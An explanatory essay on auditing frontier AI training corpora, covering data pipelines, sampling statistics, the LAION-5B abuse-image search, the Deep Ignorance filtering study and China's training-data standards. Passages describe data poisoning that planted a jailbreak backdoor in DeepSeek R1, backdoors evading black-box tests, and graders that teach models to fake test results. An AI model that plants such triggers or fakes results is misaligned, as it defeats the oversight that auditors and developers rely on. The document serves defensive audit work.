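# What a Third-Party Audit of a Frontier AI Training Corpus Would Involve

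## What a training corpus is and what an audit of it has to establish

A training corpus is all the data a company uses to train an artificial intelligence model. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, most of it is text, such as web pages, books, program code, scientific papers and conversations. Training has two broad parts. Pretraining comes first and is the larger part. In it, the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, more deliberately chosen datasets. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and only a few companies make them.

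A third-party audit of a training corpus is an examination of the data by someone independent of the developer. The auditor has to know how such a corpus is made, because every step involves a decision that changes what the model learns, and few of those decisions can be detected in the finished corpus.

### From web crawl to pretraining mix

Most pretraining text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links across the web and save the pages they reach. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the public archive Common Crawl holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, about ten times what the largest models use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also run their own crawlers. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) points out that nobody outside the companies knows how those crawlers discover new pages or which ones they fetch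 first. Research on web crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites, so a corpus can be skewed before any filtering.

Developers add text licensed from publishers and platforms, records of how people use their products, and material they pay people to write. The licensing deals are mostly secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on their openness, and only IBM disclosed its licensed sources. Datasets also pass from one developer to another. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a Korean model on English web text and code that Nvidia had collected and published. It also describes masking personal information in the corpora the model's developers collected themselves, but an auditor would have to ask Nvidia how it handled personal information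 in its data.

Filtering comes next, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a fairly typical sequence for web pages. The developers blocked web addresses known to be malicious and used a small classifier to keep only documents it confidently identified as English or Chinese. They then used a second classifier to filter sensitive content, removed duplicates, and judged quality with two specially trained language models. Each filter wrongly removes some documents and wrongly keeps others, and someone had to decide what "sensitive" or "good" meant to train the sensitivity and quality filters.

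Duplicates matter because text on the web is constantly copied. The usual tool for finding them is MinHash, which computes a short signature for each document so that texts with many phrases in common get similar signatures. Comparing signatures then replaces comparing whole texts. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes running MinHash over tens of billions of documents in a single pass for a small Chinese-English model. Developers already run computations on every document, which is a reason to doubt a developer's claim that its corpus is too big to search.

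Developers weight the sources of the remaining data, so that mathematics or code counts for more than its share of the web. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 10 trillion tokens of general training, followed by another trillion from the same corpus after filtering it again at a much stricter threshold. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mixture that changes continuously over the whole run. To establish what a model learned from, an auditor therefore needs the weights and the order of the data as well as a list of files, since a document in a favoured subset may count several times over.

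A growing part of the corpus is synthetic, meaning that other models generated it. For a programming model, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists code with machine-written summaries, translations between programming languages, and generated tests. Synthetic data is harder to oversee than text bought from a publisher or data vendor. The seller can confirm a sale, but a developer can generate synthetic text in private, as *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) warns.

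### Post-training data

Demonstrations are the simplest kind of post-training data. Each one pairs a request with a good reply written by a contractor or another model, and the model being trained learns to imitate the reply.

A preference comparison consists of a request, two replies, and a label showing which reply is better. The developer usually trains a separate model on many of these comparisons to score replies, then adjusts the main model to produce replies that score highly. Some methods skip the scoring model and train the main model directly on the comparisons. Comparisons are hard to inspect one at a time because both replies may be harmless, and any bias lies in the pattern of choices across thousands of pairs.

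Developers use synthetic documents to shape a model's character as well as its skills. These documents look like ordinary pretraining text (articles, stories, memos), but developers generate them with a model to instill a particular belief or trait in the model being trained. For example, a developer might generate several thousand fictional news reports about an assistant that admits its mistakes.

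A reinforcement learning task consists of a problem, often an environment to work in, such as a folder of code, and a grader that scores the attempt. The grader may be a set of software tests, an answer key, or another model with a marking scheme. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Because the model produces the text it learns from during training, an auditor has to ask for the saved attempts as well as the tasks and the grader's code. If a grader accepts a faked test result, the model learns to fake results, even if no document in the corpus recommends it.

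The line between pretraining and post-training has blurred. DeepSeek added agentic data (records of multi-step work with tools) in a "mid-training" phase, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Solar Open 2 was trained on reasoning and agent data in the final part of its pretraining. An audit that covers only pretraining or only post-training could miss data that a developer classifies under the other.

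### How large a corpus is

DeepSeek reports pretraining DeepSeek-V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens. JoyAI-LLM Flash used 20.7 trillion, Mellum2 about 10.6 trillion and A.X K2 about 8.2 trillion. In its table of models up to August 2025, Epoch AI lists 30 trillion for Meta's Llama 4, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The last figure should be treated with caution, because the table lists 23 trillion for the smaller model that OpenAI released with it. Token counts are also not strictly comparable, since developers cut text into tokens differently. The 12.5 trillion tokens of *Motif 3* would come to more than 15 trillion under the other schemes its developers tried.

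Nearly all these figures come from companies that release their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. There is no such public evidence for the leading closed models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed no data size for the flagship models that Wan and colleagues examined.

The calculations here use a hypothetical corpus of 100 trillion tokens, divided into 100 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, though real documents vary enormously in length. The total is about three times the reported size of DeepSeek-V4's corpus, which seems a reasonable guess for a frontier model given Epoch AI's estimate that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year.

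Reading the example corpus at one minute per document would take a person about 190,000 years. A program that spent a thousandth of a second on each document would finish in about 28 hours on a thousand processors. People can therefore read only a tiny sample, but software can check every document if someone can specify what to look for.

### Completeness, content and effect

An auditor has three separate questions to answer. The completeness question is whether the data provided for the audit includes everything the model was trained on and nothing else. The content question is what that data contains. The effect question is how the data affected the model. An auditor can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

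Completeness is the least intuitive, because a developer can publish everything and still not prove that nothing is missing. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain why in *OPEN-1B*. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits of the sum, and different chips use different orders. Anyone who reruns a published training recipe therefore ends up with slightly different weights and cannot tell whether the cause is rounding or a handful of undisclosed documents. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every operation and released a model of 1.6 billion parameters, tiny by frontier standards, whose every pretraining step an outsider can replay and match bit for bit. If volunteers replay all the steps and all of them match, they will know exactly which documents went into pretraining, but they will not have learned what those documents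 contain.

Suppose an auditor searches the example corpus for instructions for making a nerve agent and finds none. If the developer left a folder of chemistry papers out of the handover, even a sound search can't show that the full corpus lacks those instructions. Finding none in the full corpus still would not show that the model is unable to help, because the model might piece the method together from ordinary chemistry. Hausenloy and colleagues, who favour governing AI through data, concede that some capabilities and behaviours may not trace back clearly to particular training examples.

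Testing the model, by contrast, can reveal an effect but not its cause. Say a tester finds that a model sides with one government whenever a question touches on a border dispute. The cause could be the mix of news sites in the crawl, the tastes of the people who marked preference comparisons, or documents that somebody planted, and the tester cannot tell which from the result. The result also doesn't show whether the developer has disclosed all its data.

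### Dangerous content, poisoning and skew

Dangerous content is material that could help someone do serious harm, such as a protocol for making a pathogen more transmissible, or that is illegal to hold, such as images of child abuse. An expert or a good classifier can often recognise it from the document alone. Deciding what to do about it can be harder. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of racist text, which a developer might want to remove but which a model may need to be trained on to recognise racism.

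A poisoned document is one that somebody deliberately placed in the corpus to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. Often the aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a 2025 case in which a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get round the model's safety guardrails. Poisoned documents are rare by design and may not look unusual. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. In the example corpus, 250 documents would be one in every 400 million.

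Value-relevant skew is a tilt in the data that shifts a model's attitudes, loyalties or dispositions, whether or not anyone intended it. It is a property of the whole distribution, so an auditor can miss it by reading documents one at a time. For example, a million newspaper articles sympathetic to one side of a border dispute may each be decent journalism, with nothing to flag in any of them. The auditor has to measure proportions and then say what they should have been, but there is no agreed standard for deciding that.

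Banerjee and Aarne rank ideological bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because it is fairly easy to find with ordinary evaluations. Donaghy and colleagues are less confident, writing that some biases are difficult or impossible to detect until someone analyses the specific domain. Both could be right, since there are many tests for party-political bias, but a bias in how a model treats, say, its developer's competitors will probably go unnoticed until somebody checks for it.

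### What an auditor may see

How much of this an auditor can do depends on access. The usual vocabulary comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which took three terms from software testing and added a fourth. With black-box access, the auditor can only prompt the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor full access to the model, including its weights, the intermediate values it computes, and the option of training it further. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests.

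Casper and colleagues also tabulate which techniques need which access, and they list evaluating data under outside-the-box access alone. An auditor with a full copy of the weights still cannot read the corpus. Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests because there are too many possible inputs to try, so a backdoor can survive testing if nobody happens on its trigger. Access to data lets an auditor investigate poisoning and trace a fault to its source. The paper cites researchers who searched widely used datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

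*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), however, argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the actual system. That seems right for a corpus audit, since data and documentation describe what went into the model and someone still has to test what came out. Establishing completeness also requires a way to link the particular data to the particular weights.

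Outsiders have very little of this. Wan and colleagues scored thirteen companies on whether they disclose the size, languages and subject areas of their training data, give any third party access to it, and describe it well enough for others to replicate. The average score was 15%, and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero. Disclosure laws in California and the European Union now require summaries, though Orr finds the early ones vague. Open weights do not solve the problem either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The models that do come with their data, such as OLMo and Apertus, are mostly research projects.

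## Dangerous content: the LAION-5B search and the Deep Ignorance filters

Because developers keep their corpora closed, most of the evidence on searching for dangerous content comes from datasets that anyone can download. The right search method depends on the type of content. Images of child sexual abuse are illegal to possess, and child-protection bodies keep lists of those they have identified, so an auditor can search for specific files. Nobody has a complete list of documents that could help someone make a biological weapon, so the auditor has to define the subject and then find software that recognises it.

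### Searching LAION-5B for known images

LAION-5B is a public dataset of about 5.85 billion image links, which the non-profit organisation LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Each entry gives a web address, a caption and some automatic scores, including an estimate of how likely the image is to be pornographic. Model developers download the images separately. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the dataset. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) at the Stanford Internet Observatory.

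The search relied mainly on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. A cryptographic hash changes completely if any bit of the file changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash is based on what a picture looks like, so it stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture. Microsoft's PhotoDNA service compares perceptual hashes with those of abuse images that investigators have already identified. Neither kind of hash can find an image that nobody has reported.

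Thiel describes the steps of the search in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). He sent image URLs to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images itself. The service accepted about five queries a second by default, and at that rate checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. He therefore began with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such images, then confirmed or rejected the matches.

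Thiel also used the confirmed images to find more. The dataset came with a numerical summary of each image's content, and he searched for the entries whose summaries were closest to those of confirmed images. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. He ran the candidates that matched nothing through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which could find images that were on no list, and the Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones. He also compared the cryptographic hashes in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC).

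The search found 3,226 suspected items, and outside bodies validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). That is about one confirmed image in every 5.8 million entries. Thiel called the total a significant undercount, because the lists of known images are incomplete, classifiers make mistakes, and about 30% of the links he checked were dead. He told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true figure was two to five times what he had found.

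Thiel's team never held the images. Microsoft's service fetched them, and the Canadian centre viewed them. In the United States, viewing, searching for or possessing such material is a federal crime even by accident, as 404 Media explains, and most research institutions have no exemption. An auditor of a closed corpus would need a similar division of labour, with software doing the matching and a legally authorised body confirming the results.

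### What the 2024 re-release changed

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. If it had deleted only the links to abuse images and published the rest, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of those links. LAION (2024) therefore removed far more entries than it had to. The new version, Re-LAION-5B, leaves out about 65 million entries that had both a high "unsafe" score and suspicious keywords, and a stricter edition leaves out 176 million. People with old copies can delete the same entries without learning which ones were illegal.

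To find the illegal ones, LAION obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and a further set from Thiel. It compared them with hashes it had recorded for the original images in early 2023 to guard against anyone swapping the pictures behind the links. Nobody had to open a link, and an image could match even if it had since gone offline. The comparison found 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford search. If a developer recorded a hash of every file on arrival, auditors could check a corpus in the same way years later, against lists that have grown since.

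LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound, but it is one only for exact copies of images already on the lists, and LAION's own figures show how much those lists can miss. The 16.2 million hashes from the two child-protection bodies produced at most 1,147 matches, so at least 1,089 of the links, nearly half, came only from Thiel's hashes. This is probably because his search started from perceptual matches and could recognise altered copies.

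A search can also flag too much. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of publicly available items before training its models and reported 1,098,047 of them to NCMEC as suspected abuse material. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of these, a precision of 0.4%, so an auditor who took the raw count as a finding would have overstated the problem about 250-fold. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* quotes Amazon's explanation that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold for matches. It also relays NCMEC's complaint that the reports contained neither the files nor their hashes.

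### Filtering biology text in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text on a hazardous subject before training stops a model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed only the data. For the hazardous subject, they used "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A public multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, measures this knowledge, and its makers had also collected 24,453 research papers as examples of it.

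The filter had two stages. For the first, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of the example papers, and kept 6,178 terms as a blocklist. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of these terms. About 92% of pretraining documents passed this stage and skipped the second. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents checked the flagged documents and cleared those it classified as harmless.

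The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final phase with more scientific text. The "weak" filter added the classifier in the final phase only, where it cut removals to 4.96%. A third version used the classifier throughout, with a much higher threshold, and removed 0.94% of main-phase documents. In the 100-billion-document example corpus, choosing the strong filter over the third version would remove about 7.5 billion more documents.

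The blocklist's measured recall, the share of bad items it found, was 98%, and its precision was between 44% and 58%, depending on the test set. Its recall on ordinary web text is unknown. Most of the test documents were research papers, or versions of them that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The rest were web pages that O'Brien and colleagues had picked from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them.

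Precision was probably much lower on the real corpus than on the test sets, where more than a third of the documents were ones a filter should remove. If that share were one in a hundred in the corpus, a filter that removed 8.42% of documents could have a precision of at most 12%. O'Brien and colleagues looked at a few documents that even the weak filter had removed, including a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

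Even so, the filters worked. O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

| Filter | Hazard test, multiple choice | Hazard test, options unseen | General ability, average of four tests |
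|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version and lost little or no general ability. They still beat chance on the multiple-choice version, which may reflect leftover knowledge or skill at guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, or further training, the finished models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had removed. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the project's summary for general readers, explains that scores rose but the filtered models remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. A rival safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous topics, failed quickly, even when the new training text was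 only Wikipedia articles. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering did much less when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous topics and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one, so a filtered model that can search the web may recover what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can search could find the same text without a model. That is a fair point about facts, but a model may also help someone apply them.

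### What developers report

When O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none had said precisely what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they judged success. OpenAI wrote in the model card for its open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

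Anthropic gave more detail later that month in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which tested six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents to test them on, so they had language models write harmful and harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what to flag, scored best but was too expensive to run over the whole corpus. They instead used a much smaller model they had trained for the task, which scored almost as well.

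They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, measured from the level of guessing, so the filtered model still had two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop.

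Chen and colleagues also tried the top-scoring classifier as a second step after the small one. The model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this is because real web documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. An auditor should remember this result when a developer cites a high score on its own test set. The post omits other details, including what share of the corpus the filter removed and which released Claude models, if any, Anthropic trained on filtered data.

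### What an auditor would check

The auditor should start with the developer's definition of "dangerous", because every later number depends on it. LAION had used keywords to screen its original dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords made little sense, since people who share abuse images do not label them "underaged". Thiel added that a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION filter out every known image. For weapons-related text, the auditor would want the written policy, the labelled examples, the threshold, and the names of the experts who decided how to distinguish hazardous work from ordinary virology.

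The auditor would next measure the filter's error rates on a test set that the developer has neither written nor seen. The test set should resemble the corpus, with papers, forum posts, lecture notes and badly scanned books, in several languages. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, was trained only on English, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why it wrongly removed translation exercises. It could also miss hazardous text in other languages for the same reason.

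Recall is the harder rate to measure, because nobody knows how many dangerous documents a real corpus contains. An auditor can instead plant a known number. Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar test for poisoning, in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. To test a content filter, the auditor would write documents on proxy topics, mix them into a copy of the raw data, have the developer run its usual filter, and count how many remain. If the filter catches all of 300 planted documents, the auditor can be 95% confident that its recall on documents of that kind is at least 99%. The result would not apply to other kinds of document, so each format and language needs its own batch.

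The planted documents must stay secret until the test is over, and the developer must then delete the copy so that none of them is used in training. For illegal images, the auditor can plant harmless pictures and temporarily add their hashes to the list of known items. Nobody would have to handle abuse material to find out whether the matching works.

The auditor also needs to see what the filter removed. A random sample of a few hundred removed documents gives a fair estimate of the filter's precision, and it may show that the filter has removed public-health reporting or one country's news. The full set of removed documents is sensitive because it gathers the most hazardous text in the corpus in one place. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish theirs, and a developer would probably insist that auditors read the documents on its premises.

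The auditor would learn much less from reading a random sample of what the filter kept. If one document in 10,000 of the example corpus is dangerous and the filter has 98% recall, it would remove 9.8 million dangerous documents and leave 200,000, or one in every 500,000 that remain. The auditor would do better to read documents that scored just below the threshold and to run a second, independently built classifier over everything the filter kept.

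### Dangerous knowledge from harmless documents

Even if a search finds nothing dangerous, a model might piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. The evidence for this is strongest for images. Thiel accepted that an image generator can combine what it has learned about children and about adult sexual activity, so it does not need abuse images to produce new ones. One proposed remedy is to remove all pictures of children. Cretu (2025) tested this with a harmless stand-in, pictures of children wearing glasses. Current detectors could not find every child in a dataset, and with only a small percentage of the pictures left, a user needed just a few more attempts to generate a child wearing glasses than with an unfiltered model.

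The evidence is mixed on whether a language model can work out filtered facts from the rest of its training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had trained on plenty of ordinary biology and still did no better than guessing on the harder test, so at that size they could not. But they were small, they had trained on 550 billion tokens rather than tens of trillions, and the test measured knowledge of facts more than reasoning. A frontier model can infer far more from general science. O'Brien and colleagues call for studies of how filtering works on larger models. They also suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge found in few documents than on tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can learn from almost anywhere.

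Searching for abuse images is still worthwhile despite the objection, because every copy of such an image harms the person in it, whatever the model can do. The search for weapons-related text, however, is meant to limit what the model can do, so the auditor also has to test the model. That means asking it hazardous questions directly, then with relevant papers in the prompt, and then after fine-tuning it on such papers. If the developer is also willing to train two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, as both O'Brien's and Chen's teams did, the auditor can measure the filter's effect.

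## China's sampling standard for training data

An auditor who has estimated how much bad content a corpus holds still has to decide how much is too much. China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in effect since 1 November 2025, sets pass marks for the data used to train chatbots and other generative AI services offered to the public. It is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology: Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or the "service standard" for short. The English translation is by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

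The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard. According to Tech Jack Solutions' guide to the rules, such a standard becomes binding in practice when regulators refer to it in enforcement. The service standard supports filing, a procedure companies must complete with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

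The pass marks date from February 2024, when National Technical Committee 260, which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It required companies to assess their own compliance and submit the report when they filed. The 2025 standard kept the pass marks but moved the test methods and the list of failures into appendices marked "for reference". Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the 2025 standard, so large developers probably expected to meet the pass marks.

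### The three pass marks

| Check | Data examined | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | A random sample of no stated size | At most 5% of content fails |
| Reading by people | At least 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% of items pass |
| Scan by software | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% of items pass |

A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of a source's content fails, the developer may not use any of it. Developers must also filter all their data before training.

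The standard sets no sample size for checking sources, so a company that checks too few pages could accept a bad source by chance. If 8% of a website's pages fail and the company checks 100 of them, it has about an 18% chance of finding five or fewer failures and accepting the site. If it checked 1,000 pages, it would almost never accept the site.

The software scan would cover 10 billion of the example corpus's 100 billion documents, so chance would hardly affect the result, and the main source of error would be the software itself. If 3% of the documents were failing ones and the classifier recognised 60% of those without flagging any good ones, it would flag 1.8% of the corpus, and the corpus would pass. The standard also allows a developer to use the same classifier to filter the corpus and then to check it. The check would find almost nothing, because the filtering would already have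 removed everything the classifier could recognise.

### What counts as a failure, and who decides

The service standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, pornography, and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by sex, age or region. Five are commercial, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with stricter requirements, such as medical ones, and do not count toward the 5% limit on sources.

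An item fails if it contains any of these risks, regardless of severity, so a sexist joke and a terrorist recruitment video each count as one failure. The list does not mention instructions for making weapons, so an assessor would have to place them under a broad heading such as national security or content that the law prohibits.

Under TC260-003, a company could assess itself or hire a third party. A self-assessment needed signatures from the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and its legal review, though one person could sign in two roles. The 2025 standard has no signature rule. It is presented as a reference for regulators and third-party evaluators, but it does not require anyone outside the company to draw or read the sample.

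### Source records under GB/T 45652-2025

A companion standard, in force since the same day, deals only with training data. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security Specification for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training and Fine-tuning Data* (2025) repeats the three pass marks, except that its 4,000 items come from the corpus as a whole. Its main addition is record-keeping. Developers must record the address of each website they collect from, the contract or licence for each dataset they obtain from others, and the consent of users whose data they take. Each item must carry its source as metadata, and the assessor checks at least 1,000 items for each kind of source. The agency's 2024 draft required only 100.

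Developers must also keep training batches separate and label them so the data can be traced. An auditor could start from these labels when addressing the completeness question. Neither standard requires proof that the labelled batches are the ones the developer used.

The rule that every source must supply at least 1% of the data of its type is hard to apply to a web crawl. It limits each type to 100 sources, but a crawl draws on millions of websites, so developers could comply only by counting the web, or large parts of it, as a single source. However, the 5% limit in the service standard works best when each domain counts separately.

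Post-training data has to meet a stricter test. After filtering, it should contain no known risk content, and the assessor checks this on a sample of 10% or at least 1,000 items. If another company's model generated the data, the developer must record the provider, the model version and the date.

The companion standard recommends that developers look for poisoned data, including items with special features that make a model answer wrongly on particular inputs, and check post-training data against human values and ethics. A developer can skip both checks and still comply. The service standard tells developers to inspect the finished model regularly for backdoors, but it doesn't specify a method.

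### Estimating a rate from a sample

Suppose an assessor draws 4,000 documents at random and 160 of them fail. The best estimate of the failure rate in the whole corpus is 160 divided by 4,000, or 4%, which is exactly the limit. A different draw would give a slightly different answer. The standard error measures how much such answers typically vary:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the sample's failure rate and n is the number of documents sampled. With p = 0.04 and n = 4,000, the standard error is 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.4% to 4.6%. In the example corpus, that is 3.4 to 4.6 billion failing documents.

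The formula does not include the size of the corpus, so a sample of 4,000 documents measures a failure rate about as precisely in a corpus of 100 billion documents as in one of a million, provided every document had the same chance of selection. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many sampled documents.

The interval means that corpora near the limit pass or fail partly by luck. A corpus with a true failure rate of 3.5% would pass about 96% of the time, and one with a rate of 4.5% would pass about 7% of the time. Those odds are reasonable for a single sample, but a company that assesses itself could draw ten samples from the 4.5% corpus and have about an even chance that at least one would pass. An outside auditor should therefore choose the documents, using random numbers the developer cannot predict, and only the first result should count.

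The formula breaks down when the assessor finds no failures, because it then gives an interval of zero width. This can happen in the service standard's separate check for personal information, where the assessor draws at least 4,000 items and every item containing such information must have the person's consent or another legal basis. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that all n items pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the "rule of three". If all 4,000 items pass, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/4,000, or 0.075%, which would still allow 75 million failing documents in the example corpus.

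These calculations account only for sampling error. They assume that reviewers judge each document correctly, but two careful reviewers may well disagree about what harms the national image. The results also depend on what counts as an item, which neither standard defines. A 300-page book with one pornographic page is one failure in one item if the developer stores it whole, but one failure in 300 items if it is split by page.

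### What the sample catches and what it misses

At one minute per document, one person could manually check 4,000 documents in only about 67 hours. A sample of that size would almost certainly reveal any common type of content. If a developer forgot to filter out pornography and it made up a tenth of the corpus, the sample would contain about 400 examples.

Sampling also helps auditors compare sources. Suppose an auditor samples 1,000 pages from each of two forums, and 2% fail on the first and 6% on the second. The 95% intervals are about 1.1% to 2.9% and 4.5% to 7.5%, so the second forum is clearly worse, although the auditor could not be sure its true rate is above 5%. A developer can use these results to decide which sources to drop or clean before spending money on training.

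A random sample of this size is unlikely to include very rare documents, even when they are the most dangerous ones. LAION-5B had one confirmed abuse image in every 5.8 million entries, so more than 99.9% of random samples of 4,000 entries would have contained none.

It also cannot measure skew, because the assessor judges items one at a time. The standards require several sources for each language and type of data, and a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign data, but set no target for the balance of opinion.

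### Safety and censorship

In China, following the rules can itself skew a corpus. The failure list includes inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image. CSET describes the rules in the draft companion standard as covering content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. But much of the list would be uncontroversial elsewhere. CSET notes in its introduction to TC260-003 that risks such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement are widely recognised internationally.

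Companies use the same tools to enforce both parts of the list. The service standard's reference methods include a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week, with at least 200 for each of the eight "core values" risks. The library can include both dissidents' names and slang terms for child abuse.

*China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes results of both kinds. Chinese models censor answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Researchers outside China also told the Journal that Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. Filtered training data may explain only part of either result, since companies also screen what users type and train their models to refuse some questions.

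An auditor in another country could keep the sample sizes and replace the list, but whoever writes the new list would have to decide whether, for example, a novel with a racist narrator or a pamphlet calling for a revolution counts as a failure. Reasonable people will disagree about such cases, and a failure rate has no meaning until they are decided. If the auditor publishes the list with worked examples, readers who disagree with it can at least see what the rate measures.

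### How the standard is enforced

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications built on filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). The announcement gives no test results, so outsiders cannot tell how close any corpus came to the limits.

Services offered to the public without the required filing risk removal, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. In September 2026 the regulator publicised ten recent enforcement cases, which Xinhua reported in *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Recent Enforcement Cases* (2026). Two involved AI services that had skipped the required safety assessment. Regulators ordered one offline and warned the operator of the other. None of the ten cases concerned the contents of a training corpus.

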